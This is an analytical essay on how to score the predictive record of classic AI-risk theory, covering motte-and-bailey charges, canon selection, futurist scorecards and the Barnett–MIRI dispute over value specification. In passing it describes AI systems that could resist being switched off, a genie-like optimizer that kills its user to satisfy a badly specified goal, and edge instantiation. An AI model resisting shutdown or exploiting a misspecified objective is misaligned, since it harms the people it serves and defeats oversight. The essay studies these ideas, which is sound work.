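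Since 2023, people on LessWrong have had a name for this pattern, "mob and bailey". Their remedy is to pick one person, ask what specifically that person believes, and ignore everybody else until that conversation is over. One commenter under Sotala's post had already proposed a similar rule, under which the charge is legitimate only if the same person shifts between the claims within one work, or within several works that are supposed to be consistent. On this view the concept is fine, but people misuse it when they hold everyone who accepts a label responsible for every opinion expressed under it.

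Judging each person separately works very well for conversations, and it also works for texts, since a critic can go through Yudkowsky's predictions and then Christiano's. But it can't detect a division of labour. If Otto frightens people into selling their houses, and Vera's job is to reassure the newspapers that the flood committee is full of moderates, each of them is consistent, and Tom will never find anything wrong by checking them one at a time.

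### Shackel's reply

In his 2014 post, Shackel responds to people accused of the tactic who had objected that the accusation was unfair because different speakers were making the bold and the cautious claims. He agrees that this would be a good defence against a charge of fallacy. But because the motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, he thinks critics may treat different people who declare their adherence to it as a group. Otherwise, he says, critics could not expose true believers who advance the bold claims under cover of others who defend the cautious ones.

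This logic is hard to fault. A set of claims that includes an indefensible one doesn't become defensible just because a different member of the movement is responsible for that claim. But the argument requires people to "declare their adherence" to the set, and the classic theory has no equivalent of a church's creed or a party's manifesto. Even where such a text exists, a member can disagree with parts of it, as another commenter under Sotala's post observes. Barnett and colleagues complain at the start of their essay that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They mean this as a difficulty for critics, but it is equally a difficulty for anyone using Shackel's argument, because there is no shared text for members to have declared adherence to.

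Bostrom accepts Omohundro's idea about convergent goals but rejects the word "drive". A critic can fairly treat the two authors together when attacking the idea, and has to leave Bostrom out when attacking the psychological urge that "drive" suggests.

Criticising a doctrine also differs from accusing its adherents of a strategy. A strategy requires people who know about the cover and use it. Shackel gives no way to tell such people from the twelve independent speakers, so his reply shows that a group charge is possible but not when one is true.

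### Benefit and correction

The comments under Sotala's post are more useful here because they suggest what an honest moderate would do. One commenter expects such a person to admit, at least when challenged, that other members of the group are saying crazy things, and to treat those members accordingly rather than ignore it for the sake of solidarity. The same commenter is suspicious of moderates who gain too much from the extremists they fail to challenge, and points out that this arrangement already has a name, "good cop, bad cop".

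Benefit alone is weak evidence, because a group can gain from behaviour it had no part in. Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" for what happens to a moderate organisation when a more extreme one works on the same issue. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* describes an experiment on this effect with a main group called PlanetVeg and a more radical one called SuperGreens. PlanetVeg behaved in the same nonviolent way in two of the conditions, but participants supported it significantly more when SuperGreens was violent than when SuperGreens was peaceful.

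Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. It had the pollster YouGov survey the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week trying to block the M25 motorway around London. It concluded that radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups working on the same issue, though it also found signs of some polarisation. A before-and-after survey can't exclude the effect of other events that week, and Social Change Lab suspects that the effect is strongest in large movements whose factions are easy to tell apart. Still, if moderates can gain without agreeing to anything, a critic who shows that Vera gained from Otto's warnings has shown only that she had a motive to keep quiet.

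Public correction is a better test. A commenter, Viliam, says he can't stop anyone from believing that LessWrong endorses some stupid claim, but he can always say publicly that he doesn't endorse it. He becomes suspicious of people who deny the claim in private but carefully avoid denying it in public. His test is whether they would post in their own group's channel that the claim is false. If they refuse, and the next day share someone else's post asserting it, he thinks they have been using the denial as a fallback.

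This test needs limits too. Another commenter objects that people who answer every insult to their group will spend a lot of time on questions from strangers, and nobody has a duty to correct everything a distant ally says. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence than declining to answer a direct question about a close colleague's claim. Since nobody can go back and ask such questions about older texts, the nearest equivalent is disagreement published at the time. Bostrom's objection to "drive" dates from 2012, long before anyone could compare it with a chatbot. A disagreement that an author first mentions after a prediction has failed should count for less.

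The LessWrong user Raemon applies the same worry to AI in *mottes and baileys in ai discourse* (2025). Raemon thinks MIRI's staff phrase things carefully on good days but not on bad ones, and that many people around them share their fears and are hardly careful at all. Raemon proposes stating the bold claim openly when asking people to agree to a simple one. Raemon thinks MIRI mostly does this, for example by saying outright that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres, but that other groups have not always been so open. The simple claim in this example is the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is already very bold by most standards and is cautious only compared with what MIRI wants governments to do about it.

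One commenter replied by openly defending the opposite approach. The commenter would present two messages together on television, that many people the audience likes agree superintelligence shouldn't be built, and that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. The commenter thinks it usually isn't worth the audience's attention to explain that those people don't all accept the second message, but that it would probably be a mistake to say falsely that they do. The commenter is deliberately recommending something close to the cover that Shackel describes. Whoever arranges the broadcast is responsible for it. The people on the list agreed only to the statement that superintelligence shouldn't be built, and they become responsible for the second message only if they learn how the campaign is using their names and are content to let it continue.

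### Three cases

A charge against a group is therefore fair only if one member is responsible for what another said. Vera has to answer for Otto's prediction if she signed it, gave it as a reason for her own advice, or speaks for a committee that issued it. Tom must also show that she had a real opportunity to disown the prediction, and that she presented her cautious claim as what they had both meant all along while Otto kept repeating his prediction. If he can, the charge applies to Vera and Otto, but not to others in town who worry about the river. Tom can say that Otto is wrong without showing any of this.

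Suppose a researcher writes an essay saying that catastrophe is nearly certain, and a colleague at the same institute cites it as the reason their work is urgent. When a critic attacks the essay, the colleague says that nobody at the institute has ever claimed more than that the risk deserves study. The next fundraising letter cites the essay again. The charge is fair here, because the colleague used the bold claim, denied that anyone had made it, and then used it again. The citation matters only because the colleague relied on the essay's claim, since researchers also cite work to disagree with it or to borrow a single definition.

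Two people who write a book together are both responsible for what is in it. Working in the same building makes shared views more likely, but it isn't enough to support a charge against a group. Matthew Barnett treats three MIRI authors as holding one view about human values, and whether that is justified depends on what each of them wrote about it. MIRI's position also changed over time, from an early refusal to predict the outcome to a grim estimate in 2025. This would be a retreat only if the grim estimate had come first and someone at MIRI denied the change.

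The charge fails against a campaigner and a technical author who never endorsed each other, even if the campaigner's protests bring the author readers. Relations between campaigners and technical authors can be openly hostile. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes Stop AI, which, according to PauseAI, began because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let Stop AI's eventual founders take illegal direct action. A Stop AI protester later jumped on stage at a conference for effective altruists and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chairs a trust connected with the AI company Anthropic. It would be very odd to treat the careful statements of people in that audience as cover for Stop AI.

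The campaigner may still be at fault alone. If a campaigner cites a technical paper showing that some AI systems could resist being switched off, and tells a crowd that it proves everyone will die, the campaigner is arguing from the cautious claim to the bold one. The paper's author has done nothing wrong, and would share some responsibility only by, say, sharing the speech with approval and then telling journalists that no serious person believes such things.

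If one editor of an unsigned wiki page writes a bold sentence and another adds a cautious paragraph below it, the page is inconsistent, but nobody has retreated. Even an edit that softens the bold sentence after criticism may be an honest correction by somebody who never agreed with it. If the page has a public history, a critic can see who changed what and when, then check what those people said elsewhere. Somebody who links to the LessWrong wiki and writes "this is my view" has also adopted the text as it stood that day. If they later deny having held the bold claim in it, the charge applies to them and not to the wiki's other editors.

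## Which texts should count, and how the choice changes the score

A critic can check a charge against one author by comparing what that author wrote before and after an objection. Scoring the whole theory means comparing its texts with how AI systems have since behaved, so someone first has to choose a canon, the set of texts that will stand for the theory, from several thousand candidates. Anyone choosing now has already seen how language models behave, and can usually tell which texts will make the theory look good or bad. A rule for choosing texts limits how far they can use this knowledge, but at least six rules are plausible, and they select different texts.

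### Six rules

Authors would often like critics to count only what they still endorse. That rule includes recent books and revised pages and excludes anything they have retracted. It is the right rule for finding out what somebody believes today, and few people would want to defend everything they believed when they were young. But it can't measure foresight, and it strongly favours defenders, because authors can disown their failed predictions and keep the successful ones. It can also exclude a lot of work. Yudkowsky disowns on his website everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*. Defenders sometimes discount a text less formally, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI does with one early essay in the dispute about human values.

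One option is to count the texts people read or cited most. That includes *Superintelligence*, the best-known of the Sequences and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, but leaves out most technical papers and nearly all forum comments. The argument for this rule is that a claim in a bestseller shaped far more opinions than a footnote in a conference paper. The rule tends to favour critics, since writing for the public is usually bolder, though Bostrom's preface is an exception. Readership also changes with the evidence, because people share old essays that seem to have come true or have become embarrassing. A scorer who uses this rule should therefore count readers and citations from before the results came in.

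A scorer who prefers the most precise texts will mostly read papers and leave out talks, dialogues and the looser essays. This helps defenders when the precise claim is only that something is logically possible, as with the orthogonality thesis. No chatbot's behavior could be evidence against such a claim, so marking it "correct" gives the theory a point it couldn't have lost. Precision can also hurt defenders, because a forecast that names a year can turn out to be completely wrong.

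Only one of the six rules, counting what people wrote before the evidence arrived, is designed to test foresight. It leaves out later clarifications, including Yudkowsky's 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which can help a reader interpret the 2007 essay but can't serve as a prediction. The rule disadvantages whoever has changed their mind most, which in this dispute often means MIRI, and it doesn't show whether the current version of the theory is right. It also needs a cutoff date. A cutoff of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would admit the ten threat models that DeepMind compared that year, while a cutoff at the end of 2018 would exclude them all.

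Another approach is to count only load-bearing premises, those without which an argument no longer supports its conclusion. For example, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027. The essay's clearest miss was its claim that openly available models would fade. A defender could read this as saying only that the very best models would stay private, which was still true. The scorecard grades the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice, such as treating the numbers inside a model as state secrets, depends on it.

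Under this rule, defenders can't weaken a claim below what their conclusion requires, and critics can't treat a careless aside as though the theory rested on it. But someone has to reconstruct the argument first, and people reconstruct it differently. It still seems the best of the six rules for scoring a theory, provided it's combined with a cutoff date.

Critics can also score what readers took the theory to say. An alignment researcher wrote a forum post to clarify what he called the Misspecified Goal Argument, roughly that a very capable AI with even a slightly wrong goal will end up working against people. When a reader asked whose argument this was, he said he had looked briefly for a good citation and hadn't found one, but many people he talked to seemed to believe it. He added that if he met someone new from MIRI, he wouldn't know whether it was their main reason for worrying, but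 he would assume so for someone in LessWrong's wider circle who shared MIRI's outlook without working there.

His answer is one person's impression of his own conversations, and a survey would be better evidence. But it describes a belief that may be common among supporters even though no well-known text states it in that form, so searching the texts would not find it. Scoring that belief is fair if the scorer reports the result as a finding about supporters. The rule mostly favours critics, because people drop qualifications first when they repeat an argument, and it becomes unfair when a critic uses it to blame the authors for what supporters believe.

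### Five claims and five texts

An invented case shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that five texts by flood forecasters in Vera's town contain, between them, five claims about the coming winter:

1. It will rain more than last year.
2. The river will rise above its usual winter level.
3. The riverside path will close.
4. Water will reach the houses on the main street.
5. The dam upstream will fail.

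Claims 1 to 3 come true, and claims 4 and 5 don't.

| Text | Claims in it | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| The most-read book | 1, 4 | 50% |
| A technical paper | 1, 2 | 100% |
| A wiki | 1, 2, 3 | 100% |
| An interview | 1, 2, 4 | 67% |
| An essay that its author has disowned | 1, 2, 5 | 67% |

Otto counts every text and finds five different claims. Three came true, so he gives the forecasters 60%. Vera drops the disowned essay, which was the only source of claim 5, and gets three out of four, or 75%. Tom scores only the book because, he says, nearly everybody in town learned about the flood from it. He gets 50%. A fourth person wants to be fair to the forecasters as a group, so she counts only claims that appear in at least three texts. That leaves claims 1 and 2, both of which came true, so her score is 100%.

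All the scorers did the arithmetic correctly, and each can give a respectable reason for their rule. Small changes to a rule also change the score. If a claim needs to appear in only two texts, claim 4 counts again and the last score drops from 100% to 67%. If the scorer counts every appearance of a claim separately, ten of the thirteen appearances are of true claims, so the score is 77%.

The 100% score deserves the most suspicion, even though the rule behind it, which requires wide agreement, sounds the most even-handed. Claims that many authors share are often the safe ones. Any forecaster will say that it might rain more than last year, but only a few will predict that the main street will flood. The rule therefore tends to remove the bold claims before anyone scores them.

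None of these figures shows whether people should have sold their houses. Suppose the forecasters argued that heavy rain would raise the river, that the river would then reach the main street, and that people there should therefore sell. Their advice depended on claims 1, 2 and 4. Two of the three came true, but grading the argument at 67% would be misleading, because the one failed claim was enough to make the advice wrong. Percentages suit a list of separate predictions, but when an argument needs all its steps, it is better to report which steps held and which failed.

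### Garfinkel's six examples

In June 2022 a dispute of this kind broke out over Yudkowsky's own record. In his recent essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky had treated human extinction from AI as practically certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk and governance, worried that newcomers were accepting this because of who wrote it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that they shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had spent a long time on the subject.

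He gave six examples and sorted them by how disputable they were. He considered two fairly clear-cut:

- In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also announced a new programming language, Flare, in very confident terms.

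Garfinkel called the next three somewhat disputable, because nobody yet knew whether Yudkowsky was wrong:

- In 2008 he was highly confident that a small team with little computing power could make a sudden leap to powerful AI.
- In the early 2010s he treated the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, though Garfinkel thinks they had important gaps.
- In 2016 he relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about rational choice. Garfinkel thinks that other researchers have since shown these to imply little or nothing about how such systems will behave.

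The last example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and said that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. In a footnote, he conceded that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits it. He thought it was fair here because many people already held Yudkowsky in very high regard and Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something, and admitted that he hadn't properly read some of the technical documents he mentioned.

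A reader of the LessWrong link to Garfinkel's post asked why he hadn't chosen examples that weren't cherry-picked. Garfinkel later explained that, some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come away thinking that some dramatic and confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. For the post, he used the examples that came to mind. He first meant to present them as Yudkowsky's main guiding predictions, but he realised that he couldn't defend this claim and didn't want to spend the time on a thorough review, so he dropped it and labelled the examples cherry-picked. He now regards it as a significant oversight that he didn't describe this process in the post.

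He abandoned his plan to select "the prediction that guided his work at each stage" and instead labeled his examples cherry-picked. The plan was better because other people could have checked that selection rule by proposing a different prediction for some stage or pointing to one that came true. Calling the examples cherry-picked is honest, but readers can't work out from that how much to discount them.

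The most detailed objection was a long comment that went through the examples in order. The commenter complained that half of them were more than fifteen years old and came from a period that Yudkowsky had explicitly disowned. He compared the nanotechnology essay to something dug out of a person's high-school papers, and listed some foolish beliefs of his own from those years. He quoted the notice on Yudkowsky's website, which says to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as "written by a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. He also pointed out that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. He said that he and Yudkowsky both still believed the more recent claims, so it made no sense to demand that Yudkowsky acknowledge them as mistakes.

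Another commenter replied that the notice was irrelevant, because people can disavow an opinion but "this disavowal doesn't erase a bad prediction" from their record. The first answered that it mattered a great deal, since someone who visibly learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it. Garfinkel said this was one of his main questions. He had looked for Yudkowsky's account of what he had learned from the nanotechnology forecast and how he had applied it to AI, but hadn't found one. The commenter then quoted a passage from one of Yudkowsky's later dialogues about "a certain teenaged futurist" whose 1999 estimates were badly wrong. Yudkowsky partly excuses him because almost nobody put probabilities on forecasts then, and praises him for being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed".

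It is debatable whether that counts as learning from the mistake, but the point about the record seems right. If disowning a prediction removed it from the record, anyone could have a perfect record by disowning every failure. The notice is also evidence, in addition to the prediction, about how Yudkowsky's judgement may have changed, but its weight depends on when he gave up the nanotechnology forecast. If he did so well before 2010, he changed his mind while the question was still open, which is to his credit. Giving it up afterwards would not earn him that credit. Garfinkel says it isn't clear when Yudkowsky dropped it.

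The comparison with high-school essays is weaker, because most teenagers with strange opinions about nuclear power don't spend years of their careers on them. As Garfinkel understands it, the nanotechnology forecast was a major reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. He also noted that it closely resembles Yudkowsky's forecast in 2022, since in both cases a new technology would very probably kill everyone soon. It is therefore fair to include the earlier forecast in an assessment of Yudkowsky, though a single forecast by a twenty-year-old shouldn't carry much weight.

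Garfinkel later conceded that readers could fairly call his central claim under-supported, because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's failures against his early insight into the subject. He added that he might now leave out the coherence arguments, since the comments had shown him a more favourable reading of Yudkowsky's use of them.

### An author's record and a theory's record

Much of the argument under Garfinkel's post is easier to follow if two questions are kept separate: how far to trust Yudkowsky when he gives a probability, and whether the classic theory is right. Garfinkel was asking the first, and said he mostly wasn't engaging with the substance of the arguments about AI.

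Everything Yudkowsky predicted about technology, including what he has disowned, is relevant to the first question, but most of it isn't relevant to the second. In 1999 he hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive before nanotechnology, and by Garfinkel's account the institute began by trying to build such an AI as protection. Yudkowsky made the failed forecast before he held the theory people now want to score, so it can't count against orthogonality or instrumental convergence. The programming language doesn't count against them either.

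Of the six examples, only the three disputable ones concern the theory. Two of those are judgements about how strong an argument was, which no observation of an AI system can settle directly. The third, the 2008 claim about a small team, is about what happens in the world, but whether its failure would weaken the theory depends on whether the theory requires a fast rise in capability. Garfinkel and the long comment's author disagreed about whether it does.

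A disowned essay always stays in its author's record. It belongs in the theory's canon only if other people relied on it, and in that case the author can't withdraw it on their behalf. If Bostrom had built an argument on a page that Yudkowsky later took down, Bostrom's argument would still depend on the page's claim being true.

Comparing authors raises another difficulty. One commenter, who thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, still objected that counting misses rewards people who say little. The commenter argued that most of his colleagues lack a mixed record only because they never made any big claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who open up a new subject. This is a good objection to ranking people by their failures, but a less convincing defence of a particular probability. Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker's probabilities don't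 necessarily deserve unusual weight, and it matters for practical decisions whether the chance of extinction is 5% or 99%.

### How earlier scorers chose and counted

In 2022, two large projects tried to score predictions scattered through decades of a writer's prose. They are especially useful here because they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

The first began with Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who was defending the value of long-range forecasts about AI. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and had warned against looking only at those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he therefore wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. He remembered that science fiction had a "Big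 Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He then commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score their predictions.

Arb left out the fiction and gathered as many digital copies of books, essays and interviews as it could find, 475 files covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It searched these for predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, and worked with contractors to score the hundreds it found. Each prediction got one of three grades: right, wrong, and ambiguous or near miss. Arb also recorded how far ahead the author was looking. Most predictions had no date, so for these it generally used the average time span of that author's dated predictions. It noted whether each prediction was about technology alone or technology's effects on the economy or culture, and rated its difficulty from 1,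 for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested.

Karnofsky's results, for predictions at least thirty years ahead, leave out the ambiguous cases and near misses:

| | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult only | Difficult, technology only, with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) | 83% (5 of 6) |
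| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) | 55% (6 of 11) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) | 0% (0 of 1) |

Asimov's score nearly doubles between the first column and the last, while Heinlein's falls to zero. The strictest column rests on only six predictions for Asimov and one for Heinlein. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up the Arb study by saying the writers weren't great but weren't terrible. Karnofsky called their collective record "fine", but admitted that there was no clear benchmark for that.

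In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists. He took the names from Wikipedia's list so that he wouldn't be choosing them himself, and excluded a few people whose predictions he couldn't find or grade. Everyone who remained did very badly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu then added some better predictors from memory for contrast, and warned that this second group wasn't an independent sample.

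Luu chose different people from Arb, but he also graded more strictly, taking each prediction as written and counting near misses as wrong. He left out statements that something "may" happen, since these are true whatever happens. If Arb had counted its ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong, Asimov's overall score would have been 35% instead of 44%, and his 83% would have become 50%. That is harsher than Luu's own rule, which drops truly ambiguous cases, but it shows how much one grading decision can change the score.

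Luu also thinks Arb was too generous about what it counted as a prediction. One item it graded "unambiguously right" was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and he is right that a question can't come true. Karnofsky gave examples of each author's hits and misses and linked to the complete lists, which is more informative than any of the percentages because readers could judge for themselves how impressive the predictions were.

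Kurzweil's case is the most striking. A magazine-style article credited him with 86% accuracy, citing Wikipedia's list of his predictions. Luu graded that list as it stood when the article came out and found 4 correct out of 59 (7%), or 7 out of 62 if he included some doubtful items. Because both scores relied on the same list, the choice of texts can't explain the gap between them.

Smaller gaps between scores appear even when a scorer is trying to be fair. Luu gave nine predictions by the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 as written, and between 7 and 8 if roughly right counts as right. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 48% counting only full hits, 57% with half credit for partial hits, and 59% if partial hits are excluded, as Karnofsky excluded near misses. In *How did Leopold do* (2026), another evaluation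 of Aschenbrenner's essay, the clearest miss was a forecast that AI revenue would be running at $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when the best figure was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad, especially since it wasn't yet April.

Scorers may disagree about how many predictions a text contains. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage tested whether language models could repeat part of Arb's work. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a newspaper article by Asimov and asked it to list the predictions about technology. It found between 6 and 17 on different runs, while a stronger model, o1, found between 12 and 17. In the run he reports, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same grade. One likely reason for the mismatches is that the model combined statements that Arb had listed separately.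 Newer models would probably be more consistent, but people can disagree about this too, since one person can read "AI will seek power and resist correction" as a single claim and another as two.

Combining several people's grades also causes problems. In one project, volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions and could skip any they liked. Of all their votes, 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the votes for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true". He also doubted that volunteers drawn largely from LessWrong were the right judges.

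These percentages don't account for how confident the writers were. Karnofsky deliberately didn't ask Arb to record that, because he wanted to know whether the writers could make interesting predictions that sometimes came true. He treats overconfidence as a separate failing, and his example is a 1967 book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later study judged about 45% of their forecasts accurate, which might be respectable for hard questions. But Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener were claiming 90 to 95% confidence, which would make the same result dreadful. The same applies to the classic theory, since Carlsmith and MIRI could be equally right about the mechanism of a catastrophe and still deserve very different grades for their probabilities.

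### A procedure to agree on beforehand

These attempts suggest how supporters and critics of the classic theory could score it together. They would need to accept the procedure before anyone looked up an answer, and it could go like this:

1. **Decide what the score is for.** A score for an author includes everything that the author predicted on the subject, disowned or not. A score for the theory covers the claims that its argument needs, whoever wrote them.

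2. **Fix the date and the texts.** Both sides agree on a cutoff date and use archived copies from before it. Each side then names ten texts, and they add the ten that other writers had cited most by that date. Neither side can remove a text. A defender can't exclude an embarrassing essay this way, and a critic can't build the whole canon out of embarrassing essays.

3. **List the claims before grading any.** One person from each side goes through every text, since picking passages from a text is as easy to abuse as picking texts. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which the organisation checked its own scenario of rapid AI progress, set a good example by commenting on the scenario's passages in order. The two lists will differ, as Spicer's did from Arb's, so the pair has to merge them. For each claim they record the exact words, any hedge, the date, and whether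 and when the author took it back.

4. **Mark the claims that the argument needs, and say what would count against each.** The scorer of Aschenbrenner's essay stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it much harder to move the goalposts later. A claim that no observation could count against stays on the list but earns no credit.

5. **Have outsiders grade every claim.** They belong to neither camp, and nobody skips items. The grades are right, wrong, near miss and unresolved, and the report gives the number of each, so that readers who dislike one way of treating near misses can apply another.

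6. **Judge difficulty by what people believed at the time, and grade a rival in the same way.** Without a comparison, nobody can say whether 50% is good. Hanson is an obvious choice, since he argued with Yudkowsky in print in 2008. Garfinkel thinks that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data has held up better, but that his praise for Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down facts, now looks like a clear mistake.

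7. **Publish the whole table and pay for corrections.** Arb offered $5 for every cell that it changed because of a reader's objection.

The fourth step would cause the most argument and should get the most effort. If the two sides can't agree whether the theory needs some claim, they can report the result with and without it. Reporting both results is better than averaging them because readers can see which disagreement the result depends on. The step also stops defenders from padding the list with safe claims. Luu noticed that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly dull, such as that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, and they did nothing to support his bold claims about accelerating progress.

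Many of the theory's claims would end up as unresolved, because much of it concerns systems that are more capable than people and able to act without their permission. A well-behaved chatbot is only indirect evidence about those. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's grades similarly wrote that scores on a programming test are measurements, whereas calling a model "aligned" is still only a claim, which nobody can grade until something goes badly wrong. Critics may suspect that "unresolved" is a polite way to protect the theory, and it could become one. Graders can guard against this by writing down, for each unresolved claim, what sort of system would resolve it and what that system would have to do.

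The procedure can't remove hindsight, since the people listing claims from a 2007 essay already know what chatbots can do. Having an opponent list the same claims helps, but two people can overlook the same thing. The procedure would also be slow. Arb's project took three authors about eight person-weeks, most of it spent collecting texts, even though they weren't in dispute with anybody. But for claims about systems that don't exist yet, the two sides could agree on the texts and tests now, before either knows which choice would help its case.

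## Did the theory say that human values would be hard to specify?

The dispute about human values is the best documented of these disputes because the critic and the defenders quoted the same passages and explained how they read them, although nobody had agreed beforehand which texts or tests would count. It grew in 2023, after people had used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for some months. GPT-4 usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions, so some people thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should admit that alignment was easier than they had expected.

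The dispute mixes up three claims:

1. AI would not understand human values.
2. It would be hard to obtain an explicit function that rates outcomes roughly as people would.
3. AI would not care about human values, even if it understood them.

A good con man understands what his victims value but doesn't care about it. His understanding also doesn't give other people a way to rate outcomes, since he can lie about what he knows or say nothing. An explicit function would give them one, because a programmer could call it from another program with an outcome and get back a score. The problem of producing such a function is called "value specification" or "value identification", and much of the dispute is about what MIRI's authors meant by those terms.

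### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argues that MIRI's authors should change their minds. He says at the start that he is not accusing MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand human values, and he accepts that its authors generally expected extra difficulty in making an AI care about them. But he thinks they used to say that a function specifying human values would be hard to obtain, that GPT-4 is evidence that it is easier than they said, and that they now talk as if making an AI care had been the only hard part.

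Barnett argues that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and it will answer openly and nearly as well as an average person. He expected later models to handle more than text, so developers would soon be able to use a model's answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as a human. The function's existence wouldn't make any AI care about its scores, but developers would have something suitable for an AI to care about. Barnett takes finding such a thing to be one of two problems that MIRI used to describe.

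In a later exchange he explained why this should matter even to someone who thinks the hard part is making an AI care about human values. If those values are complicated, the AI has to care about something complicated. But a reference to a function can be short even when the function is very long. With the function available, developers would only need to make the AI care about whatever the function scores highly, which is a much simpler target.

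Bensinger asked what this would solve, since an AI could already ask a person. Barnett answered that having the function in a computer was considerably more valuable. That limited point seems right, because a program, unlike a person, can rate millions of outcomes during training.

A bigger difficulty is that Barnett defines the problem in two ways. In the main text it is the problem of specifying a function that "can be optimized safely". In a footnote it is the problem of writing a function whose judgements fairly accurately match those of ordinary people. A function could easily meet the second definition but not the first. Suppose it agrees with people about 999,999 outcomes in a million and greatly overrates the last one. Hardly anyone would notice in conversation, but a powerful system that searches all million outcomes for the highest score will pick the overrated one. Barnett knows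 about this problem, which early writers on LessWrong called edge instantiation, and lists it among the difficulties of value identification. GPT-4's good answers are evidence that people can get a function that agrees with them about familiar cases. They are much weaker evidence of how the function would hold up when a powerful system searches for the outcome it rates highest.

Barnett replies that demanding more than human-level moral judgement is unreasonable, and that MIRI's authors didn't demand it. In the 2007 essay on wishes, Yudkowsky wrote about all the judgements "you would make", and seemed to treat them as contained in one person's brain. In a later post, he said that by "alignment" he meant getting an AI that probably wouldn't kill literally everyone, not matching exact human values. He thought even this weaker goal was too much to ask of existing techniques.

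One commenter, explaining what they took to be MIRI's view, said that people's answers to moral questions are not the same thing as their values, and that a powerful AI optimising hard for those answers would kill everyone. On this view, a somewhat weaker AI that doesn't kill anyone straight away isn't enough, because it may help to build its successors, which have to be safe too. So MIRI's authors can accept an imperfect goal and still reject a function that merely sounds like a sensible person.

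### The early texts

The user of the Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* identifies his mother with a photograph and enters his goal as a distance rather than in English. The machine therefore never misunderstands a request, but carries out a badly written specification exactly. It also has a button for regretted wishes, and it strongly avoids any future in which the user presses that button. When he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

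The essay supports both sides on different points. Yudkowsky describes attempts to patch the wish as turning into "a giant lookup table" of the user's judgements about every possible course of events, which is a pessimistic claim about specification. But he concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares the values that led someone to make the wish, which is a claim about what the genie wants. He doesn't suggest that a clever genie would fail to understand people.

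Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) gave MIRI's side its slogan. Barnett points out that Bensinger was warning about an AI that follows its programmed objective too faithfully, though people quote the title to mean that an AI could understand its instructions and disobey them out of indifference. The programmers have to write the objective while the AI is still too simple to help, and by the time it understands what they meant, it is already acting on that objective. They can't tell it to become friendly once it is clever enough to know what "friendly" means, because someone has to code that instruction too.

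Bensinger agreed with this reading but thought the essay was poor evidence about MIRI. He wrote it soon after first learning about the subject and posted it before he worked there, although some of the staff liked it. He said some of its points now seemed false or confusingly written, such as the suggestion that programmers could simply give an AI a handwritten utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). It is fair to discount the essay as evidence about MIRI, but it still shows that in 2013 at least one person who later spoke for MIRI thought that writing the objective was a serious problem.

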